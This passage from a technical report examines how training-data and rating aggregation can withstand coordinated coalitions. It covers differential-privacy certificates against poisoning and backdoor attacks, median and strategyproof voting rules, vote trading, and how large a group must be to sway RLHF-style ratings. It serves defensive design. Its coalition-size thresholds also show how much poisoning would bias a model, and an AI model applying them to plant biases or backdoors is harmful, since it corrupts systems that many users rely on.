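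*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves the certificates further by using more of what is known about the noise. It replaces the single pair ε and δ with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. It also treats additions and deletions separately, since a coalition that adds ten examples has a different effect from one that adds five and deletes five. Its certificates for DP-SGD are tight, meaning that nobody can improve them without more information about the model, and in experiments they are stronger than those of Liu and colleagues. They can also cover backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the input the model later receives.

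Suppose a label records whether the noisy mean of 100,000 ratings exceeds some threshold, and it comes out one way 90 percent of the time. The published guarantee of ε = 0.1 certifies that this result will remain the more likely one if up to ten people change their ratings. The exact Gaussian calculation, with μ = 0.02 for each person, certifies the same for up to 64 people.

The latest framework, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), lets a designer set separate limits on how many training examples an attacker changes, how far each example and label moves, and how much the attacker alters the input to the trained model. Its randomness comes from sampling subsets of the data and adding noise to the examples. It assumes that the attacker replaces existing examples and can't insert new ones, so it suits a group of current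 contributors better than an influx of new accounts.

Certificates take a lot of computation because the designer has to estimate p₁ by training the model many times. If 100 models all give the same answer, the designer can be 95 percent confident only that p₁ is above about 97 percent. With two labels and μ = 0.02, that bound certifies the answer against a group of 94 people. Training 1,000 models that all agree would raise the number only to 137. Each certificate also covers just one input, so a refusal certified for one wording of a request might still fail for another.

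### Choosing C and σ for a target coalition

The clipping threshold C affects how hard coalition members push compared with honest contributors, though it doesn't change the ratio of the coalition's push to the noise. On CIFAR-10, the median gradient length early in training was 3.97 and the 75th percentile was 21.83. If C is 21.83, a member who sends a full-length gradient pushes 5.5 times as hard as the median example, but if C is 3.97, the member pushes no harder than at least half of the examples.

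A sensible way to choose C is to measure gradient lengths on trusted data, try values at and below the median length, and keep the smallest one that leaves the model accurate enough. The right value depends on the task. At ε = 1, the smallest C gave the best accuracy on the photographs and the worst on the digits.

The designer can choose σ based on the size of the coalition. To keep the coalition's total push over the whole run no larger than the noise, σ must be about qk√T. By the Gaussian formula, a coalition whose total push equals the noise could raise an outcome's chance from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The table assumes batches of 1,000 and one example per person. The last column gives the noise along any one direction after the software divides by the batch size.

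| Coalition size k | Contributors | Steps | σ needed | Noise in the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.0045C |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 0.045C |
| 2,600 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,163 | 1.16C |
| 2,600 | 100,000 | 100 | 260 | 0.26C |
| 2,600 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 116 | 0.12C |

The average gradient can't be longer than C, even if every contributor in the batch pushes the same way. In the third row, the noise along each direction is larger than C at every step, and it affects every parameter. A large model trained this way is unlikely to learn much. Larger batches don't help, because they also let in more coalition members and so require a higher σ.

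The loss in accuracy varies so much between tasks that it has to be measured in a trial run. The experiments on four datasets give only a rough indication, because their strictest setting was ε = 1 for a single example, and the same guarantee for a group of 100 would require a per-example ε of about 0.01.

The designer needs less noise when there are more contributors or fewer training steps. Training fewer parameters also reduces the harm from noise, because the noise affects fewer of them. Many developers therefore start with a model trained on public data and use DP-SGD only for the final tuning, as Solanki and colleagues did with the photographs. The guarantee then covers only the tuning data, so clipping and noise don't limit a coalition that gets its material into the public data.

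## Choosing an aggregation rule that groups cannot gain from misleading

Clipping and noise weaken a coalition's push whatever its members want. A designer can also remove the motive for some kinds of coordination by choosing an aggregation rule (a rule that turns many people's input into one result) under which no group gets a better result by misreporting its views. This holds for coalitions of every size, so the designer doesn't need to estimate k. But the rule only stops people from gaining by exaggerating, hiding their views or trading votes. A large group that wants a biased model can still move the result by reporting its views honestly.

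### What counts as a gain for a group

Economists use two definitions of group strategyproofness. Under the weak definition, no coalition can find a joint lie that leaves every member strictly better off. The strong definition also rules out joint lies that help at least one member and leave the rest no worse off. Mandal (2023), in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*, prefers the weak definition because it considers only lies that every member clearly has a reason to join.

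For a shared model, the strong definition is safer. Suppose three people can set how formal a chatbot is, on a scale from 0 to 1. One wants 0, another wants 1, and the third doesn't care and abstains. The rule takes the median of the reports, or the lower middle value if there are two, so the result is 0. If the person who wants 1 persuades the abstainer to report 1, the median becomes 1. The persuader gains and the abstainer loses nothing, so the rule fails the strong definition, though it satisfies the weak one. Most contributors to a large system are indifferent to most topics, and an organizer might recruit them with a small payment or a friendly request.

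Preventing this can require a rule that ignores how many people want each outcome. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) studies groups of three or more in which each person either has a favourite point on the scale or doesn't care at all. If every point on the scale must be able to win, only one family of rules resists even pairs of people in the strong sense. In these rules, the designer fixes a target in advance. If the target lies between the lowest and highest favourites, it wins. Otherwise, the favourite closest to it wins. With a target of 0.5, if 99,999 people want 0.9 and one person wants 0.1, the result is 0.5.

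These rules resist coalitions of every size, but as with the false-name-proof voting rules, the number of people who hold a view hardly affects the result, so most designers will have to settle for the weak definition.

Even the strong definition doesn't cover bribery in general, because it includes only members' preferences about the result, not payments they receive from others. A hired rater's report has the same effect on a median as an honest report from someone who wants the same result as the person paying the rater.

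### Why most voting rules are open to manipulation

In the 1970s Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved a theorem about rules that involve no chance, can return at least three different results, and let people rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, either one person decides everything or somebody can sometimes gain by lying.

Groups can gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda scores behind ordinary RLHF. Suppose five annotators rank three responses, and a response gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three annotators rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank B first, A second and C third. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B both falsely rank A last, B wins by 7 points to 6. One of them acting alone could at best produce a tie.

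The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options. Majority voting is then group strategyproof in the weak sense, because a coalition's members could all gain only if they all preferred the losing option, and they would already have voted for it. The theorem also doesn't apply when people's preferences follow a known pattern, as they may when the options lie along a scale.

### The median on a single scale

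Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the scale and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. People's preferences about how long a model's answers should be, or how cautious it should be, may fit this description. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, credit Moulin with showing in 1980 that no group can gain by misreporting such preferences when the rule picks the median favourite point.

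Suppose five people want a caution setting of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.14. If the two most cautious people both report 1, the mean rises to 0.26, which both prefer. The median stays at 0.1 because their reports were already above it. They could only lower it, by reporting something below 0.1.

The same reasoning covers any coalition. Only people whose favourites are above the median want a higher result, so a coalition that benefits from a rise must consist entirely of them, and they can't raise the median. Likewise, a coalition that benefits from a fall must consist entirely of people whose favourites are below the median, and they can't lower it. If a coalition has members on both sides, any change leaves one side worse off.

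On a single scale, a rule that is safe against individuals is usually safe against groups too. De and colleagues' proof shows why for rules that never return a point outside the range of people's favourites. Such a rule depends only on those favourites. Suppose the honest result is x and every member of the coalition wants something higher.

1. Replace each member's preferences with new ones that have the same favourite but rank everything above it ahead of everything below it. The favourites haven't changed, so the result is still x.
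2. Let the members switch to their planned lies one at a time. If a switch raised the result, that member would have gained by lying alone, which the rule doesn't allow.
3. Every switch therefore lowers the result or leaves it unchanged. The final result is no higher than x, and the coalition has gained nothing.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2015), in *Individual versus group strategy proofedness*, looked for general conditions under which protection against individuals implies protection against groups. It does when preferences are single-peaked or single-dipped, where single-dipped means that each person has a least favourite point and likes outcomes more the further they are from it. They also extended their conditions to rules that need to resist only small groups. Rao, Basile and Rao (2021), in *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness*, give a short proof of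 another result by Barberà, Berga and Moreno, that the two kinds of protection coincide for any rule with at most three possible outcomes. With three outcomes, this is useful only if something restricts people's preferences, since otherwise, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only rules that protect against individuals are those under which one person decides.

The designer can make a median more conservative without losing this protection by adding fixed ballots at the current setting. If 100,000 people vote and the designer adds 20,001 of these ballots, the result moves up only if at least 60,001 people want a higher setting. Adding more makes change harder, and when there is one fewer fixed ballot than there are voters, the median becomes one of the target rules that De and colleagues describe.

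The protection depends on preferences being single-peaked. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (very short answers) to 1 (very thorough ones), a user likes 0 best, 1 second and 0.5 least. If two other people report 0.5 and 1, an honest report of 0 gives a median of 0.5, while a false report of 1 gives a median of 1, which the user prefers. A pilot survey that asks people to rank several points on the scale would show how common such preferences are. A group that honestly wants a different result can also move the median, and how far it does so depends on how many other people have views near the middle.

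### Tuning a model from strategic raters

People care about many features of a language model, and developers learn about them indirectly, from comparisons between responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how a rater can exploit this. Suppose a developer picks the response with the highest total benefit to two raters. The first cares only about one feature and the second only about another. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, and response b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second.

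If both raters are honest, option a has a total benefit of 1 and option b has 0.75, so the developer picks a. But suppose the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. The apparent totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, and the developer picks b. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

With n raters, ruling out such lies completely can cut the average benefit to 1/n of the best achievable. With 100 raters, that is a possible loss of 99 percent, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. The proof turns the tuning problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Any strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, who may disagree with everyone else, or choose between two fixed responses, which may both be worthless to everybody.

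Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore make two further assumptions. Each rater's benefit is a weighted sum of d known features, and the developer can set every feature independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has three steps:

1. For each rater, estimate the weights that best explain that rater's comparisons, together with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
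3. Score each way the model could behave by its worst case within that range, and choose the one with the best score.

The most one rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to κ√(d/m), where m is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The factor κ is smaller when those comparisons cover more of what the model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain.

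The method's accuracy is harder to guarantee. If everyone is honest, the average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most an amount that grows with

√(d/n) + n√(d/m),

leaving aside constants and how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. With 100 raters and ten features, the second term drops below 1 only if each rater makes more than 100,000 comparisons. With 100,000 raters, each would have to make more than 100 billion. The method may work much better than this in practice, but the theory offers little reassurance for a system in which many people each give a few ratings. Features are also often linked, since an answer can hardly be both very brief and very thorough.

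Some developers let a neural network learn the aggregation rule, but they can rarely prove that such a rule is strategyproof. In auction design, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, the usual substitute is to search by computer for each participant's most profitable lie and penalize the network during training for allowing it. A weak search misses profitable lies, so the rule may appear safe until somebody searches harder. The standard search also considers only one participant at a time. Checking groups would take far more searches, since 100,000 contributors form about five billion pairs and many more groups of three or more.

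### Trading votes across several issues

The median method's guarantee also covers only raters acting alone. When a rule takes a separate median for each feature, raters can gain by trading votes.

Suppose three raters are deciding whether a model's answers should contain more citations, more worked examples and more warnings. The rule sets each feature to 1 if the median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative, which is what the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues does when it knows the weights exactly and each feature can range from −1 to 1. Each rater wants more of one thing and regards the other two as clutter:

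| | Citations | Examples | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's true weights | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Second rater's true weights | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Third rater's true weights | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Median | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If everyone is honest, the model gets fewer of all three. Each rater loses 3 on the feature they want and gains 1 on each of the others, so their net benefit is −1.

Now the first two raters make a deal. The first reports (3, 1, −1), pretending to want examples, and the second reports (1, 3, −1), pretending to want citations. The medians for citations and examples both become 1, so the model gives more of both and fewer warnings. The first two raters each get 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, and the third gets −1 − 1 − 3 = −5.

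Neither trader could have gained by lying alone. If only the first rater lies, the model gets more examples but no more citations, and the first rater's benefit falls from −1 to −3. The deal is also fragile because each trader does better by breaking it. If the first rater goes back to honest weights while the second keeps the promise, the first gets what they want on all three features.

| What the raters do | First | Second | Third | Total |
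|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| First and second trade votes | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| First breaks the deal | 5 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| All three support every feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Coalition-proof equilibrium takes this fragility into account and is a weaker standard than group strategyproofness. A set of reports meets it if no group can agree to change its reports in a way that benefits all its members and will hold. An agreement holds if no smaller group of its members can gain by breaking it in a way that would itself hold. The definition starts with single people, for whom it requires only that nobody can gain alone, and builds up to larger groups.

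Peleg and Sudhölter proved that honest reporting meets this standard under any rule that takes a separate median for each issue, as long as preferences are single-peaked on all the issues together. They describe a three-way deal like the one in the last row of the table. When all three raters support every feature, nobody can gain by breaking the deal alone, because each feature still has two other supporters. But if the first and second raters both return to honest reporting, warnings lose their majority and each of the two gets 3 instead of 1. The third rater then does better by being honest too, so all three report honestly again.

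How far a designer can rely on this depends on whether coalition members can hold one another to their promises. One operator who runs two accounts has no partner who might defect. Paid raters may have to send screenshots before they get their money, and members of a close community may punish anyone who defects. A platform can make deals harder to enforce by keeping individual ratings secret and giving people no way to prove how they rated, which may be enough protection against loosely organized volunteers.

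It isn't obvious that a designer should always stop such deals, because trading votes lets raters express how strongly they feel, which medians don't capture. In the example, the two-way deal raises the total benefit from −3 to 1, although the third rater loses 4 points. The three-way deal raises the total to 3 and leaves everyone better off than honest voting did.

Vote trading can also reduce the total. Suppose each rater's weight on their favourite feature is w instead of 3. The total is 6 − 3w if everyone is honest and w − 2 if two raters trade. Trading benefits the traders if w is above 1, but raises the total only if w is above 2. At w = 1.5, each trader's benefit rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while the total falls from 1.5 to −0.5.

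Another option is to combine the issues into a single choice. If the three raters vote between more of all three features and fewer of all three, they all vote for more, and each gets 1. A majority vote between two packages is group strategyproof in the weak sense, so no group can benefit all its members by trading votes. However, whoever puts the packages together has a great deal of power over the result.

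### Limiting gains with differential privacy

If the designer can't eliminate the gain from lying, they can try to make it very small. McSherry and Talwar (2007) observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that a differentially private rule does this for any preferences, without needing a single scale or independent features, and that it automatically gives some protection against coalitions.

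Pai and Roth's limit on one person's gain under that protection is 2ε, for a benefit between 0 and 1. For a coalition of k people, the limit becomes 2kε per member, because the group privacy factor e^(kε) is at most 1 + 2kε when kε is at most 1.

At ε = 0.01, ten people can gain at most 0.2 each, a fifth of the difference between the best and worst results. For 100 people the formula gives a limit of 2, which rules nothing out because nobody can gain more than 1. The earlier limit on the rise in an outcome's probability, about 1 − e^(−kε/2), is tighter and also applies to benefits between 0 and 1.

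| Coalition size k | Limit on gain from 2kε | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.99 |

With the tighter limit, the guarantee is still of some use for 100 people, though a gain of 0.39 is large, but it is almost useless for 1,000.

A paid campaign also has to cover its costs, and this helps the designer. By the tighter limit, each extra member adds at most ε/2 to the gain. If the best result is worth V more than the worst to the company behind a campaign, and each participant costs c, the campaign can't make an expected profit at any size as long as

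ε ≤ 2c/V.

In the earlier example, V was $20,000 and c was $10, so an ε of 0.001 is enough. At that setting, a coalition of 2,600 would cost the company $26,000 and could still have a great deal of influence, but that influence would be worth at most about $14,500 to the company. The calculation doesn't cover volunteers, who work for nothing, or operators who spread the cost of their accounts over several clients.

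McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism is a standard way to build a private rule for choosing among a fixed set of options. It gives each option r a score q(r), such as its number of votes, and picks an option at random with probability proportional to

exp(ε q(r)/(2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one person can change any score. High-scoring options are much likelier to win, but no single vote changes the odds by much.

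The drawback is that the winner may not be the most popular option. With probability 1 − β, its score is within (2Δ/ε) ln(N/β) of the best, where N is the number of options. Suppose 100,000 people each vote for one of ten responses. At ε = 0.01, the winner has a 99 percent chance of being within about 1,400 votes of the most popular response. At ε = 0.001, the margin grows to about 13,800 votes, which may be tolerable if the leading responses are all acceptable. To keep a coalition of 2,600 from gaining more than 0.05, the designer would need an ε of about 0.00004. The margin would then be about 345,000 votes, more than the number of voters, so the formula would no longer limit how unpopular the winner could be.

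Private rules also combine more predictably than strategyproof ones. Pai and Roth note that if two rules each satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε, a person can gain at most 4ε by lying to both. Strategyproof rules may lose their protection altogether when combined. If a model is updated regularly, the ε in the condition above has to be the total over all the updates the campaign can influence.

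### Giving people a reason to be honest

The drawback is that honesty also gains people almost nothing. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* raises this objection and adds that lying can be slightly better than honesty whatever others do. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, point out that people who want to hide their views may then lie just to keep them private. Without some reason to expect honest reports, the designer can't be sure that the result reflects what people want.

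This also makes votes cheap to buy. Suppose the difference between the best and worst versions of a model is worth $50 to a user. At ε = 0.01, this user loses at most 25 cents by reporting the opposite of what they think, while the vote is worth at most $100 to the company in the earlier example. Lowering ε reduces both limits in proportion, so it deters a campaign only because the costs of opening accounts and organizing people do not fall.

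One reply is to combine the private rule with an occasional procedure that rewards honesty directly. The paper that raised the objection gives the example of a government that can fund two of three retraining programmes. Usually the government picks the pair with a private rule based on people's stated preferences. Occasionally it picks a pair at random and assigns each person to whichever of the two they claimed to prefer. Anyone who lied about their order of preference may then be assigned to the programme they like less.

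Suppose a person values the three programmes at 1, 2 and 3. If they swap any two in their report, they lose at least 1 point when the random draw produces that pair, which happens a third of the time. At ε = 0.01, the same lie gains them at most about 0.01 points under the private rule, so honesty is better if the government uses the random draw at least 3 percent of the time. Ten people who lie together could gain up to about 0.1 points each, so the government would need the random draw 23 percent of the time. Against 100 people, it would need it 70 percent of the time. With a larger population, the designer can use a smaller ε and rely less on random draws, but the method still deters lying by individuals and small groups better than lying by campaigns.

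A chatbot developer could do something similar by sometimes giving users the style of answer they said they preferred. Chen and colleagues mention a related proposal for polls, in which everyone who votes for a magazine receives a copy of it. Rewards like these affect only people who want what they are voting on, so a hired rater who never uses the chatbot loses nothing by lying about which style they prefer.

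When there are only two options, a voting rule can protect privacy and still give voters a strict incentive to be honest. Chen and colleagues analyse an election that adds random noise to the vote count and publishes only the winner. Whatever the noise, a false vote either changes nothing or elects the candidate the voter likes less, so an honest vote is never worse and is better whenever it affects the result. As ε gets smaller, a voter's influence falls, but their expected privacy loss falls faster. With a small enough ε, even people who care about privacy do best by voting honestly.

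The same argument applies to coalitions. The noise gives one side a random head start, and people who all prefer the same option still can't do better than to vote for it. Chen and colleagues also designed a private and truthful rule for choosing a location from a fixed set of points. For more general choices they had to add payments, and answering honestly was then best only on average over the rule's random draws.

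## Estimating how large a group a voting or averaging rule can withstand

With a median, no group has a reason to misreport, but a group that honestly wants a different result can still get it if enough people join. The number needed depends mostly on how close the result would have been without the group.

### Close votes and the square root of n

Suppose 100,000 people choose between responses A and B, and each is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of everyone else. Each vote moves A's lead up or down by one. These moves partly cancel, so the lead varies around zero with a standard deviation of √100,000, or about 316 votes. About two times in three, the winner leads by fewer than 316 votes.

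Now a coalition adds k votes for B. This changes the result whenever A was ahead by fewer than k votes, so B's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to Φ(k/√n), where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Votes added for B | Share of the 100,000 | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003% | 50.4% |
| 32 | 0.03% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 62% |
| 316 | 0.3% | 84% |
| 632 | 0.6% | 98% |
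| 1,000 | 1% | 99.9% |

Contributors who would have voted for A and switch to B count double, so 158 of them do the work of 316 new voters.

With 10 million voters, √n is about 3,160. The coalition needs ten times as many people as before, but they make up 0.03 percent of the electorate instead of 0.3 percent. A campaign that recruits a fixed share of a growing platform therefore gains power over close votes.

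Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved that the same scale applies to scoring rules with any fixed number of options. These are rules such as Borda, in which each voter gives points to the options according to their rank. The argument has three steps:

1. If a first place is worth s points, k manipulators can close a gap between two options of at most sk points.
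2. By the central limit theorem, the gap that n independent honest votes leave is spread over a range proportional to √n.
3. The chance that the gap is small enough for the manipulators to close is therefore at most proportional to k/√n.

When k is far below √n, this chance approaches zero as the electorate grows. When k is far above √n and at least two options tie for the highest expected score, the manipulators can almost always decide which of the tied options wins.

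If one option is the clear favourite, even a coalition much larger than √n has almost no power, as long as its share of the voters shrinks toward zero as n grows. Suppose 51 percent of 100,000 honest voters prefer A. A's lead then averages 2,000 votes and rarely differs from that by more than about 630. If a coalition added 1,370 votes for B, B would win about 2 percent of the time. B would need 2,000 extra votes for an even chance. A designer who can estimate the lead among honest voters from trusted data can subtract 2√n from it to get a rough coalition size that the vote will withstand.

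### Between powerless and decisive

*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended the result to a class that includes nearly every common voting rule. If a coalition's size grows like n^p, with p below ½, the chance that it can manipulate the outcome is at most proportional to n^(p − ½).

That left open what happens when the coalition has about √n members. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) showed that when a coalition has c√n members, its chance of success rises smoothly with c, so a designer can't assume that a coalition just smaller than √n is safe.

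These theorems describe how the critical size grows with the number of voters, n, but they are a poor guide to the actual number. Mossel and colleagues give a formula for a coalition large enough to elect any option it likes. For three equally popular options and a 95 percent chance of success, the formula gives about 464√n. With 100,000 voters, that is about 147,000 people, which is more than the whole electorate.

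Simulations give a much smaller figure. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, simulated the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one option and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. With three options and randomly weighted votes, the coalition's favourite won with probability close to

1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n).

With 100,000 other voters, this gives 75 percent for a coalition of 316 and 95 percent for one of about 820. In these simulations, a standard algorithm quickly found the best lie even for coalitions of the critical size. Researchers had hoped that some rules would be safe because finding it would take too much computing. A designer can run the same kind of simulation with the platform's own rule and past votes.

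Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, pinned down the rate for many common rules, including Borda and plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins. In an even contest, the chance that some coalition of up to k people can change the result to one they all prefer is proportional to

min(k/√n, 1).

Each extra member raises the chance by about the same amount until k reaches the order of √n. With 100,000 voters, that amount is on the order of 0.3 percentage points.

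Making the least popular option win is much harder. Xia found that, under scoring rules other than veto, the chance is proportional to the same expression raised to the power m − 1, where m is the number of options. Leaving constants aside, a coalition of √n/10 members has about a one in ten chance of changing the winner, but with four options it has only about a one in a thousand chance of making the least popular one win.

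### When honest votes are not independent

All of these results assume that honest people vote independently. Most also assume that every possible ranking has some chance of appearing on each ballot. Real contributors read the same news and copy one another, which changes the size of the margins.

If the 100,000 voters belonged to communities of 100 that always voted alike, the lead would have a standard deviation of about 3,160 instead of 316. Adding 316 votes would raise B's chance of winning only from 50 to 54 percent. However, an organizer who won over four communities would gain 400 votes. Margins can also be smaller than √n, for instance if people tend to support whichever response is behind. A smaller coalition is then enough.

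Xia also analysed a model in which an adversary sees the honest votes and may then rewrite a fixed share of them, say 1 percent. The rewritten votes can produce a near tie, so in the worst case the chance that even one manipulator can change the result stays above some fixed level however large the electorate grows. A large electorate alone therefore offers no protection if something other than the coalition can move a fixed share of honest votes together.

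A small group can also gain influence by voting in many contests. Three extra votes change the result of an even contest among 100,000 people only about 0.4 percent of the time, but three people who vote in 10,000 such contests would change about 38 results. If they can see running totals, they can focus on the close contests. Small contests are also easier to sway, since √n is only about 14 when there are 200 voters.

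### Agreement among voters

Some voting rules resist coordinated dishonest voting better than others when honest voters have a favourite. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares rules in a simple model where each voter adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise ranks the options at random. Each rule has a critical value of θ below which a large electorate almost always contains a group that could get a result all its members prefer by voting dishonestly, and above which it almost never does.

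The critical value for plurality is easy to work out. Suppose there are four options and A is at the top of the shared ranking. A gets the votes of everyone who adopts that ranking and a quarter of the rest, or θ + (1 − θ)/4. Half of the random voters prefer B to A, and if they all vote for B, it gets (1 − θ)/2. B wins if

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/4,

which is true when θ is below 0.2. With 100,000 voters and θ = 0.1, A has 32,500 votes, while 45,000 people prefer B and could elect it by abandoning their own favourites. With θ = 0.3, A has 47,500 votes and only 35,000 people prefer B. With m options, the critical value is (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

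| Rule | Critical θ, four options | Critical θ, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality, then a runoff between the top two | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze and maximin (based on pairwise contests) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Plurality | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Borda | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 |

Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first places in each round and passes those ballots to their next choice. For a coalition to replace A with B, the rule must eliminate A while B remains. But the members all prefer B to A, so while B remains, their honest ballots never count for A, and misreporting their preferences can't take votes from it. If A has more first places than average in every possible set of remaining options, it is never last and the coalition fails. In a large electorate, even slight agreement makes this very likely. With 100,000 voters, four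 options and θ = 0.01, the expected count for A is 25,750 first places in the opening round, where the average is 25,000, and 50,500 votes against any single rival.

This doesn't conflict with Xia's result, which covers instant-runoff too, because Xia's rate describes contests without a favourite.

Durand tested the predictions on thousands of sets of rankings from Netflix film ratings and from real elections collected by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for voting reform. The sets had between three and eleven options and up to about 300,000 voters. The Netflix sets were much easier to manipulate than the elections. The model doesn't predict how manipulable a dataset is overall, but it ranked most of the rules in nearly the right order on both datasets. The main exceptions were Bucklin and Coombs, two less common rules. Under instant-runoff, fewer than 12 percent of the Netflix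 sets were open to manipulation, whatever the number of options.

Borda's position in the table matters most for shared models because, in the idealised case, a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. With ten candidate responses, 73 percent of annotators would have to share one complete ranking before the result became safe, and this figure approaches 100 percent as the number of responses grows. Switching to instant-runoff would not be simple, because annotators would have to rank every response, the rule picks a winner instead of scoring each response, and ranking a response higher can sometimes make it lose.

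The critical values help a designer choose between rules, but they aren't estimates of k. Durand's coalitions can be any size, and in the plurality example with θ = 0.1, just over 10,000 people would have to stop voting for their favourites. The coalitions contain only people who honestly prefer the new result, so the model doesn't cover a company that hires people to vote against their own preferences. It also doesn't cover rules based on average ratings.

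### A clipped mean or a median

For ratings on a scale, the designer can work out how far a coalition moves the result directly. Suppose a coalition supplies a share α of all reports and puts every one at the top of the scale. The new median is the point with half of all reports below it, and those must all be honest. Honest reports make up 1 − α of the total, so the new median lies at the honest percentile p for which (1 − α)p = ½, or

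p = 1/(2(1 − α)).

A coalition with 10 percent of the reports can move the median only to about the 55.6th percentile of honest opinion. With 20 percent it reaches the 62.5th, with 40 percent the 83rd, and with 50 percent the top of the honest range. Making the coalition's reports more extreme doesn't move the median any further, so a median, unlike a mean, doesn't need clipping.

How far the coalition can move the result depends on how the honest ratings are distributed. The next table compares the median with a mean of ratings clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The coalition submits 10 percent of the reports, all at 1.

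| Honest opinion | Shift in the clipped mean | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 52% at −0.8 and 48% at 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.60 |

The median resists a coalition better than the mean when many honest people hold views near the middle, because the coalition has to move the median past all of them. When opinion is evenly spread, the two rules resist about equally well. When opinion is split into two camps of similar size, the median jumps from one camp to the other, while the mean moves no more than usual. In the extreme case of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the median is a majority vote, so a few hundred people out of 100,000 can flip an evenly split result from one end of the scale to the other.

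A tighter clipping limit can give the mean some of the median's resistance. With the bell curve above, clipping at 0.28 instead of 1 would cut the mean's shift to 0.03 as well, but would shrink about 16 percent of honest ratings.

In the earlier example, a campaign of 2,600 people could move the mean rating by 0.052, more than the 0.03 the designer was willing to tolerate. If all 2,600 switch from below the median to above it, they move the median to the 52.6th percentile of the original opinions. If opinion follows the bell curve, that is a shift of 0.013, and it would take almost 6,000 people to move the median by 0.03, compared with 1,500 for the mean. If opinion is evenly spread, the median moves by 0.052, as far as the mean. The designer should therefore look at a histogram of trusted ratings for each kind of question before choosing between the mean and the median, since people may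 agree about tone and split over politics.

### Why no yes-or-no rule is safe from every small group

A designer might look for a rule that better withstands coalitions in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the model should refuse a certain request. Computer scientists have studied this problem as collective coin flipping. Each of n people is supposed to supply a random bit, and a rule turns the bits into a single yes or no. The members of a coalition instead choose their bits after seeing everyone else's.

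A person's influence here is the chance that changing their bit changes the outcome. Under majority rule with 100,000 people, it is about 0.25 percent. Kahn, Kalai and Linial (1988), in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, proved that if a rule for n people gives both answers equally often, at least one person has an influence on the order of (log n)/n or more. Therefore, a coalition on the order of n/log n people can make either answer almost certain.

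Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, explains this step for rules under which an extra yes vote never hurts yes. Fixing the most influential person's vote at yes raises the chance of yes by half that person's influence. The process is then repeated with the most influential person among the rest. After on the order of n/log n repetitions, yes is almost certain. If the unknown constant were 1, this would take about 8,700 people out of 100,000, or 8.7 percent. The share falls slowly towards zero as n grows and would still be about 5 percent at 100 million.

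Majority rule falls far short of this limit. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025), bribing about √n people is enough to bias it. Ajtai and Linial constructed a rule that requires bribing on the order of n/(log n)² people, which is about 750 out of 100,000 with natural logarithms and a constant of 1. But any rule that treats everyone alike, and under which an extra yes vote never changes the result from yes to no, compares the number of yes votes with a threshold. If both answers are equally likely, that is majority rule. A more resistant rule therefore has to give some people a different role from others, which contributors may find hard to accept.

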